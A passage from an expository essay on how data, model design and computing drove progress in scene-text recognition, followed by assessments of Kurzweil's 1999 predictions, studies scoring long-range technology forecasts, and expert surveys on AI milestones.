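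The training images came from Jaderberg's set and from SynthText, another synthetic set, which places words on surfaces in real photographs. Baek and colleagues also trained their best design on different mixtures:

| Training images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg's set | 8.9 million | 80.0% |
| SynthText | 5.5 million | 75.6% |
| A fifth of each | 2.9 million | 81.3% |
| All of both | 14.4 million | 84.1% |

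Training on a fifth of each set combined worked better than training on all of either one. The two generators blur and distort words in different ways, so a mixture is more varied even when it has fewer images. At this stage, another million images from the same generator would have helped less than a modest number from a new one.

Better designs also helped, but part of the gain came from doing more arithmetic, as with LeCun's digit reader. The fastest design on Baek's list took 1.3 milliseconds per image and got 69.5% right. Adding a stronger image network, a component that shares information along the word, and the straightening step raised accuracy to 82.9% and the time to 10.9 milliseconds. Producing letters one at a time instead of decoding slices added only 1.1 points and raised the time to 27.6 milliseconds.

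Baek's results also show how easily published scores exaggerate the effect of new designs. CRNN originally scored 78.2% on 3,000 images collected from the web. It scored 81.2% when Baek and colleagues rebuilt it and trained it on the same synthetic set, and 82.9% when they added SynthText. The best design scored 87.9%, which is 9.7 points above CRNN's original score, but only 5.0 of those points came from the new design.

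Later generators were designed to produce more realistic images. *UnrealText* (2020) describes one that places words inside 30 three-dimensional scenes. It also warns that tests usually ignore capitals and punctuation, which makes programs look better than they are.

### What the standard tests missed

By 2022 the problem looked nearly solved. Jiang and colleagues tested 13 programs trained on synthetic images, using six standard test sets containing 7,672 images. The programs averaged 87% accuracy, and there were only 298 images that none of them could read. About a quarter of those had the wrong label, and people could barely read another third.

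Jiang and colleagues then combined 14 public collections into 4 million labeled images of real text. On these, the same programs averaged only 66.5% accuracy. They did worst on strongly curved, tilted or vertical words, artistic lettering, and strings that were not words. They also ran words together, confused a word with smaller lettering beside it, and completed words that the picture cut off.

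The team retrained the programs on 3.2 million of the real images and tested them on difficult ones it had set aside. This makes it possible to compare the effect of changing the design with the effect of changing the data. SATRN, a design from 2020, uses a transformer and applies attention across both the height and the width of the image.

| | Synthetic training images (17 million) | Real training images (3.2 million) |
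|---|---|---|
| CRNN (2015), all difficult images | 18.0% | 30.7% |
| SATRN (2020), all difficult images | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| CRNN, tilted and vertical text only | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| SATRN, tilted and vertical text only | 15.8% | 64.7% |

Across all the difficult images, the newer design alone adds about 30 points and the real images alone add about 13, but together they add 54. Averaged over the two possible orders of making these changes, the design accounts for about 36 points and the data for 19. The design's share includes some contribution from hardware, since SATRN needs more computation than CRNN.

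Accuracy on tilted and vertical text improved much only when both the model and the training data changed. The 17 million synthetic images included only about 7,000 vertical words, so SATRN had little chance to learn vertical text from them. The 4 million real images included about 110,000. CRNN could not have learned vertical text from either set, because it shrinks every image to the same small height, which makes vertical words unreadable.

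Jiang and colleagues also collected 10 million real images without labels. They hid 75% of each image and trained a network to fill in the missing parts, which taught it what text usually looks like. They then trained it to read on the labeled images. They did this with a small network and a larger one, and trained both without the unlabeled images as well:

| | Labeled images only | Unlabeled images first |
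|---|---|---|
| Small network | 73.5% | 78.6% |
| Larger network | 74.2% | 85.2% |

The larger network was only 0.7 points better than the small one when trained on labeled images alone, but 6.6 points better when it also learned from the unlabeled images. Buying chips for a larger network would therefore have helped little without more varied images, which were the main limit. Chips still mattered, because learning from another 10 million images also takes computation, and the larger network gained the most from those images.

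*An Empirical Study of Scaling Law for OCR* (2024), by Rang and colleagues, found that errors follow a power law in the size of the network and in the amount of training data, if nothing else changes. In a power law, each tenfold increase cuts errors by the same proportion. If ten times as much data halved the errors, a program with 8% errors would go to 4%, and then to 2% with a hundred times the original data. Developers can therefore improve accuracy with either more data or more computing, but each further gain takes a larger increase.

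Rang and colleagues used their results to train a network on 6 million real and 18 million synthetic images. It averaged 97.42% accuracy on the six standard tests, an error rate of about 2.6%. By Jiang's count, wrong labels and barely readable pictures make up about 2.4% of those tests. Even an ideal program could hardly improve on Rang's score, so the standard tests can no longer show which input is scarce.

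### Reading by general-purpose models

Most new systems that read scene text are general-purpose models that accept both images and text. *OCRBench v2* tests such models with 10,000 questions, checked by people, on 31 kinds of material, including street scenes, receipts and diagrams. Most models scored below 50 out of 100 and had particular trouble with rare text, fine detail and complicated layouts.

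Larger, more expensive models don't always read text better. In the March 2026 rankings of *OCRBench v2* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading commercial models of the time, both scored 57.5 for recognizing English text. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, scored 72.4, and the 3-billion-parameter dots.mocr scored 72.0. The small models were presumably trained for this kind of reading. In any case, a shortage of computing power can't explain why much larger models did worse.

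In "spotting", which requires a model to read words and give their positions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 80.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 2.2. These rankings call for more caution because much of such a gap can come from the format models use for positions. A small Qwen model that scored 3.1 in the rankings reached 51.6 on the public questions when the organizers asked for positions in its usual format.

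Newer models read better but still make mistakes that people don't. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. They counted a question as solved if a model got it right in any of three attempts. On the reading questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.8%, its later GPT-6 Astra solved 58.0%, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.7%. These scores do not represent everyday performance, because Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models.

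Knowledge of language still misleads models on one of the questions, which asks for the text in a picture of a jagged speech bubble. The bubble contains the letters "cirto", but GPT-6 Astra, Qwen-3.8-Max and two other leading models answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. A speech bubble of that shape usually contains a shout, so the models gave the likely word instead of the letters shown. The same error occurs in the SALE and SAIE example.

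*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models can do simple tasks. It has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word. A model passes a family only if it answers every version correctly in repeated attempts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%.

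Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Misjudging positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounting objects for 23%, which leaves at most 19% for all other visual mistakes, including misreading text. Misreading text therefore caused fewer wrong answers than miscounting objects did.

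Kelly and colleagues also let models reason for longer before answering, which uses more computation per question, but this helped far less with images than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model reasons in words about whatever its image-processing stage has extracted. If that stage has turned "cirto" into "Grito", the model reasons from the wrong letters, however long it takes. These models therefore need other improvements more than they need extra compute when answering.

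It is harder to tell whether the largest models mainly need better methods or more varied images. GPT-6 Astra solved twice as many of the HumanSightBench reading questions as GPT-5.6 Sol, but successive generations differ in training compute, design and data all at once. Su and colleagues say that only a training experiment could show whether more data would close the remaining gaps. Jiang ran such an experiment with unlabeled images, but nobody has published an equivalent for the largest models.

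Chips still limit reading on small devices. Smart glasses have little memory and battery power, so they often shrink a photograph before trying to read it. As sayrachel notes, this makes small lettering hard to find and recognize. A data center could read a distant street sign from the full photograph, but the sign may be only a few pixels high when the glasses process it.

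## Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, whose company built the 1976 reading machine, published hundreds of dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Like Moravec, he expected machines to become more capable as the price of computing fell. But he went into far more detail, describing classrooms, clothing and telephone calls in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Volunteers have since judged his predictions for 2009 and 2019.

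### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil charted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought since the US census of 1890, the first to use tabulating machines. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upward, which meant the doubling time was getting shorter. He named this pattern the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2010) wrote in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that it had held for 110 years, through two world wars and the Great Depression. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to carry the trend. When one technology reached its limits, he argued, the pressure to replace it grew until somebody found a successor, and he expected chips with stacked layers to be next.

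Kurzweil thought the growth speeds up because engineers use the latest machines to design better ones. He applied the same law to biological evolution and the history of the universe. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that they could not find an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with him. They pointed out that a few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, disrupting the supposed schedule. They took the law more seriously as a description of computing alone, because few plausible events could have stopped computers from improving while industrial society survived.

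Kurzweil had less to say about software. In a passage from his 2005 book, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the programs to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Since he had the resolution of brain scanners doubling every year, he thought software would arrive on an exponential schedule too. The systems that later learned to recognize speech and hold conversations took very little from brain scans, so he was wrong about the source of the software even where the abilities he predicted appeared.

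Luu's *Futurist predictions* criticizes Kurzweil's hardware curve. One data point from before silicon chips bends the fitted line upward, and Kurzweil extended the bend into the future without asking what caused it. For decades, smaller transistors had needed proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. Engineers knew in the late 1990s that this would soon end, and Luu remembers undergraduate courses discussing it.

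### What the judges decided

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organized both assessments. For the 2009 predictions, he divided Kurzweil's text into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order and marked them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong's instructions, published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), gave predictions until 2011 to come true and counted obvious predictions in full. He told the volunteers not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether somebody who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it.

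Thirty-four volunteers returned scores for the 105 statements about 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* allowed no extra years for a prediction to come true and instructed judges to ignore the effects of COVID-19. The volunteers gave 3,078 verdicts, about 29 per statement, compared with about three per statement for 2009.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
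|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

The 2009 verdicts split almost evenly, with 43% on the true side and 46% on the false side. For 2019, only about a quarter were on the true side. The two extra years helped the 2009 predictions slightly. Some of what Kurzweil described for 2009 was also in development by 1999, whereas his 2019 predictions depended more on the trends continuing. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues called the 2009 results a validation of his exponential model. The model did much worse on the 2019 predictions, which are a harder test of it.

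Different judges could easily have moved the 2009 figures by ten percentage points. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, assessed nearly the same statements and put 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong trusted these results less because that group chose which statements to judge and could see earlier answers. Even in the larger 2019 assessment, verdicts on the same statement typically varied by about one step on the five-step scale.

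### Why Kurzweil's own score was so much higher

In January 2010, Kurzweil rated 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 (94%) as correct or "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October he counted 147 predictions and put 127 (86%) in those two groups. His leniency explains little of the gap between his scores and those of Armstrong's judges, since it applied to only 12 of the 147 predictions. Without those 12 his score was still 78%, and Armstrong's judges had also allowed extra time.

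Most of the disagreement was about how common a technology had to be for a prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he marked this as correct because most image sensors and some other specialized chips had stacked layers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie replied that such chips were a niche product, citing a market survey that projected they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory market even in 2015. Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

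Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. As evidence that this had come true, he cited smartphone apps, several of which had appeared in the second half of 2009.

Rennie had a good test for such loose readings. If a reading makes a forecast true on the day it was made, the forecaster deserves no credit for foresight. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothes. If smartphones and music players fulfill that prediction, it was already true when he made it, because some of his listeners had such devices in their pockets.

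Compound statements were also hard to score. Suppose a sentence makes four independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right. On average, 80% of the claims will be right, but all four will be right only 41% of the time. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that the cables between a computer and its accessories would disappear. In the discussion of *Kurzweil's predictions*, one reader checked the five accessories Kurzweil had listed and judged him right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. Another reader disputed the verdict on microphones. A scorer could call the whole prediction either "partly true" or false.

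Splitting the text into smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted these as two predictions, the first false and the second true. The second required almost no foresight, so splitting the sentence turned one failed forecast into a score of one out of two. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, since several statements may depend on one assumption and fail together.

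Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would be harvesting unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was harvesting computing power this way that year, but it performed only about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a quarter of Kurzweil's own estimate for the brain.

### The $1,000 brain

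Kurzweil got that estimate by multiplying 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second for each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected a computer this fast to be affordable by 2019. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* points out that his book gives the price as $1,000 in its timeline but $4,000 in its main text. He meant 1999 dollars, so these prices equal about $1,500 and $6,100 in 2019 dollars.

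In 2019 the leading graphics card for home computers was Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, with a list price of $999. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) uses a more expensive machine, Apple's iMac Pro, and gets nearly the same speed, about 10¹³ FLOP per second. The answer depends somewhat on what counts as a calculation, because neural networks can work with much cruder numbers than most programs need, and chips handle those faster. The table shows how far short of 2 × 10¹⁶ the 2019 card fell, along with the RTX 5090 of 2025, which cost about $1,000 in the money of the late 1990s:

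| Type of arithmetic | RTX 2080 Ti (2019) | RTX 5090 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit numbers | 1,500 times too slow | 190 times too slow |
| Crudest numbers suited to neural networks | 190 times too slow (16-bit) | 12 times too slow (4-bit) |

The prediction fails even at the higher price of $6,100. In 2019, that would have bought six of the older cards but not a computer to run them, and together the cards would still have been about 250 times too slow at standard numerical precision.

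A $1,000 computer of 1999 performed very roughly a billion calculations per second. Speed at that price had to double every ten months to reach Kurzweil's figure in twenty years, but it doubled about every 18 months. Growth was still exponential, but it didn't accelerate as he had forecast. Between the two graphics cards, speed per inflation-adjusted dollar doubled about every 2.7 years. If that pace continues, the prediction will come true in the mid-2040s.

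The card that missed Kurzweil's target in 2025 met Moravec's about five years early. Most of the difference comes from their estimates of the brain's computing power, and chip prices can't show which estimate is right. Supercomputers reached both figures much earlier than the card did, and no human-level AI followed. China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's in 2013.

### Whether he was better at software

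A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, and that his software predictions were "generally much better". Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotube chips to be widely used by 2019, but they were not even close to arriving. Speech recognition and translation apps, however, had recently started to work well, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this from the progress of language programs at the time.

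Armstrong published the average score of every 2019 statement, from 1 for true to 5 for false. He did not sort the statements into hardware and software, and many involve both, so any such sorting is a matter of judgment. The lowest-ranked ones fit the commenter's claim. Every judge marked the same five statements false, and all five concern virtual reality:

- Telephone calls routinely include three-dimensional images, projected by displays in front of the eyes.
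- A caller's image can fool people into thinking that the caller is in the room.
- A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available.
- People commonly use these technologies for medical examinations and for sex.
- People often prefer them even when a human partner is nearby.

The five failed predictions all depended on displays and touch devices that nobody had managed to build. They are strong evidence that Kurzweil misjudged one family of devices, but they are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones.

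The two predictions with the best average scores are little evidence about software, because neither required a program to do anything new. One, at 1.3, was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The other, at 1.4, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy. Another reader used a statistical method to look for patterns shared by many statements across the full set of scores. The strongest pattern accounted for only 14% of the variation. A sharp divide between failed hardware predictions and successful software predictions would probably have shown up more clearly.

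Some device forecasts also did well. Kling (2017), in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, credits Kurzweil with anticipating something like the Kindle, Amazon's 2007 e-book reader. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 blind people would have cheap, palm-sized machines that read printed pages and signs aloud. The handheld reader his company helped produce in 2006 matched his prediction on size and printed pages. He was wrong about signs because the software lagged behind the device. Even in 2011, the best programs misread most words in photographs.

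Kurzweil's forecast for dictation failed for another reason. He expected that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. In 2017 Kling found that the speech recognition on his phone worked quite well but was awkward for writing a blog, and he counted the prediction as a big miss. If people find it easier to think while they type, neither faster chips nor fewer recognition errors would have made it true. Judges marked many statements false because few people used a technology, even where it existed and worked. The scores therefore understate what programs could do and can't cleanly test the commenter's claim.

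### Fortner's argument about speech

In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued that the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels" (quoted on the economics blog Econlib, 2010). Computers had become several times faster in those nine years, so this was a serious objection to Kurzweil. Econlib generalized that computers have made less progress on problems that are more open-ended and require more adaptation from the machine. On this view, a forecast based on computing power may work for chess, where the rules never change, but will fail for language.

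Readers disputed Fortner's evidence. One pointed out that the flat curve on his graph came from a series of tests that ended in 2002, so it could not show later progress. In the same source, results for conversational speech ran to 2004 and were still improving. Others said that dictation programs worked very well once they had adapted to one person's voice. The reader who had checked the graph also couldn't believe that faster processors and far more memory would fail to improve recognition, even with unchanged software.

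A year later, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft made a better comparison by training two recognizers on the same 309 hours of recorded telephone conversations. One used the established statistical method, and the other used a neural network with many layers. On one set of test conversations, the statistical recognizer got 27.4% of words wrong and the neural network got 18.5% wrong. Since the recordings were the same, better data can't explain the improvement. But the neural network needed much more computation, and the team trained it on a graphics chip. In 2016 another Microsoft team reached an error rate of 5.9% on a standard test of telephone speech, matching professional transcribers.

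Fortner was right that faster computers had not been enough on their own. If the older software had only lacked computing power, nine years of better machines should have helped it more. The obstacle was its method, and once researchers had one that could use large amounts of computation and data, accuracy rose quickly on the kind of open-ended speech he had in mind. Econlib's rule described the field fairly well in 2010 but was a poor guide to the next ten years.

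### The same statements in 2026

Armstrong suggested looking at the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was right but ten years early, and in 2039, in case things take twice as long as he thought. Some have already changed:

| Kurzweil's prediction | Mainly depends on | In 2019 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain (2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second) | Hardware | False | False |
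| Nanotube circuits are prevalent | Hardware | False | False |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | Hardware | False | False |
| Most computation goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | Software | Probably false | Probably true of neural networks |
| People converse freely with simulated characters | Software | False | True |

The most complex nanotube chip listed in Harvard SEAS's *Publications* is a 16-bit microprocessor, a type silicon chips had reached by the 1970s. Data centers still buy spinning disks because the disks store data cheaply. Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, never became a large part of computing, but neural networks did. The chips companies have installed for neural networks since 2022 can do far more arithmetic than ordinary processors.

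Conversation changed the most. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* observed that people could have only a very limited exchange with an on-screen character, such as picking one of five written replies in a video game. By 2026 anybody with a phone could talk aloud to a language model about almost anything, even though a $1,000 computer was still far slower than Kurzweil had thought necessary. Part of the explanation is that he tracked the price of computing, not the quantity bought, and companies bought enormous quantities. The language model usually runs in a data center and cost far more to train than any individual could pay.

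The translating telephone relied less on data centers. In 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* summarized Kurzweil's prediction that within ten years an English speaker could call a friend in Japan, who would hear Japanese in the caller's own voice. In August 2025 Google released the Pixel 10, a phone that does this between English and other languages, including Japanese, with the translation running on the phone itself. It arrived about 16 years later than predicted. Kurzweil also expected such calls to be common, but most people have still never made one.

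Hardware predictions can also come true late. Three-dimensional chips are now ordinary, since nearly all new flash memory, the kind in phones and laptops, consists of many stacked layers. The prediction of intelligent roads has still not come true. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but the sensors and software are in the cars, and the roads have not changed.

Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance by 2019. They didn't, although video calls had worked for years. Both predictions came true for a while in the spring of 2020, without any advance in technology, when the pandemic closed schools and offices.

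## How collections of long-range technology forecasts have scored

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, so his record can't show whether long-range forecasts usually do that badly, or whether computing is easier to predict than other technologies. To find out, researchers have scored collections of old forecasts. The hit rates they report range from 3% to 100%, mostly because they chose and judged the forecasts in very different ways.

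### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% passed. This rule was strict, since a forecast failed even if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

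Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field got above 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. Among the worst were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation was that computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. The 80% doesn't cover AI itself, because Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely possibilities.

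Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for any single forecast, but wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. He notes that they called the 25 less likely possibilities even bets "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the forecasts on the main list probabilities above 83%. If he is right, they were hugely overconfident.

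Muehlhauser also notes that the study has no baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell how many of the correct forecasts were obvious at the time. Widespread business use of computers, for example, may not have surprised anyone who worked with them.

### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast's timing as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years met this standard, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

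Fye and colleagues examined nine features of the forecasts, and only the horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best for predicting when something would happen, while asking experts was best for predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic.

The forecasts assessed in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored far better over a longer horizon. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from the work of five authors in the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them judging each. The average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti counted a technology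 as available if any country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it even experimentally.

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from these rules. Suppose someone had written in 2000 that driverless taxis would carry passengers by 2020. Waymo opened such a service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The last rule in the table comes from TechCast, a forecasting project.

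| Rule | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness (Kott and Perconti) | At least experimental use somewhere by 2020 | Pass |
| Timing (Fye and colleagues) | First service between 2014 and 2026 | Pass |
| Adoption (TechCast) | 30% adoption in industrialized countries by 2020 | Fail |

If the forecast had said 2040 instead, it would have failed the timing rule, because the taxis arrived before 2028, when its window would have opened. It would still have passed the readiness rule, which doesn't penalize forecasts for being too pessimistic.

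Kott and Perconti's own figure also depends on the definition of success. It is 81% if half-true statements count as correct and 73% if they count as wrong. They judged that 89% of the statements had at least pointed to a promising direction for research. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) gives the accuracy as "76% or better", a range that excludes the 73% count.

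The study left out predictions that were too vague to judge. This helped the forecasters, but they were hurt when it turned cautious predictions ("possible, if research goes well") into flat assertions. Like most such studies, it didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

### Choosing whose forecasts to score

People remember forecasters who were strikingly right or wrong, so a collection of famous predictions is a biased sample. The software engineer Dan Luu tried to avoid this in 2022 by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of them had made too few predictions that were precise enough to score and whose dates had passed. Of the three Luu gave a percentage, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited the same Kurzweil predictions that Luu scored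 as being 86% accurate, so a score can depend even more on who judges the predictions than on the scoring rule.

Luu then added some people remembered for forecasting well, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%). Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject produces better forecasts than applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because Luu picked the second group for its success. Caplan's perfect score also shows why a baseline matters. Someone who has bet each year that nobody will land on Mars also has a perfect record, and Caplan mostly bet against other people's bad predictions.

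In a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much from the research on long-range forecasting. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. To score a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, someone would have to decide whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a 50% hit rate could mean good judgment if they were 50% sure or terrible judgment if they were 90% sure. They also had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses and concluded that the long-range ones did worse, but Muehlhauser didn't find their model of a random guess convincing.

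### Predicted dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions made since 1950 of when AI would match human abilities. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and those failed predictions resembled the rest. Even experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so most of them had to be badly wrong.

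The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. Armstrong's new analysis found a difference between groups, although the data were sparse. 54% of researchers working specifically on general AI gave dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

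Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Forecasters can predict grind quite well, because thousands of engineers making chips slightly better each year produce a fairly smooth trend. But nobody knows how to predict a new idea. Their example was a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century problem about prime numbers. Forecasts like Moravec's treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that such forecasters often didn't show that AI needed no new insights.

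Muehlhauser (2016), a separate study of past AI forecasts, found that the early optimism was real but that later writers had exaggerated it. Marvin Minsky denied making a prediction still attributed to him, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to what the field believed. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, 50 years after the survey, so the largest group was right.

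The 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from a narrow circle, with about 70% from the first AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews. The collectors found only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three relied on trends in computer power, so the collection has no forecasts from those two decades that used other methods to compare them with.

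Muehlhauser found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research impressive and largely correct, but admitted that he would never know how it would have struck him if he hadn't known what happened over the next fifty years. Hindsight creates the same difficulty for anyone who scores an old forecast. It makes a vague sentence seem to mean whatever later happened and a successful idea seem more obvious than it was.

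### What AI researchers predicted in 2016

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same questions in advance and requiring probabilities. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when each of 32 milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to.

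Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the results in February 2023. He allowed for the extra year, and so looked at what the experts had expected in the first five and a half years. By then they had given eight milestones at least an even chance:

| Milestone | Even chance within | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | Yes |
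| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 years | No |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5 years | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, using only video of the screen | 5 years | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 5 years | No |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 5 years | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 years | Yes |
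| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 years | No |

Four of the eight had happened, as had six of the other 24. Those six included writing good Python code and transcribing speech as well as a person, which both had a median forecast of ten years. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He could count only published results, so some of the misses may reflect what laboratories chose to work on.

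The experts expected about nine milestones in total, and ten happened. Levermore also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of his article. They would have scored worse if all their dates had been either one and a half times or two-thirds as far away.

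This is less impressive against a tougher baseline. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be reached, but didn't know which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored just under 0.22. The experts judged the overall pace well, but their knowledge of which abilities would come first added little to their score. This is partly because Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down, which he says penalized them unfairly.

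Their largest known error is in mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates, within 35 years, and only a 10% chance within 15. In November 2025, nine years after the forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

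Other recent scorings found that some forecasts underestimated AI progress and others overestimated it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions from a tournament it had run in 2022. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted very fast progress. Its self-assessment in early 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace.

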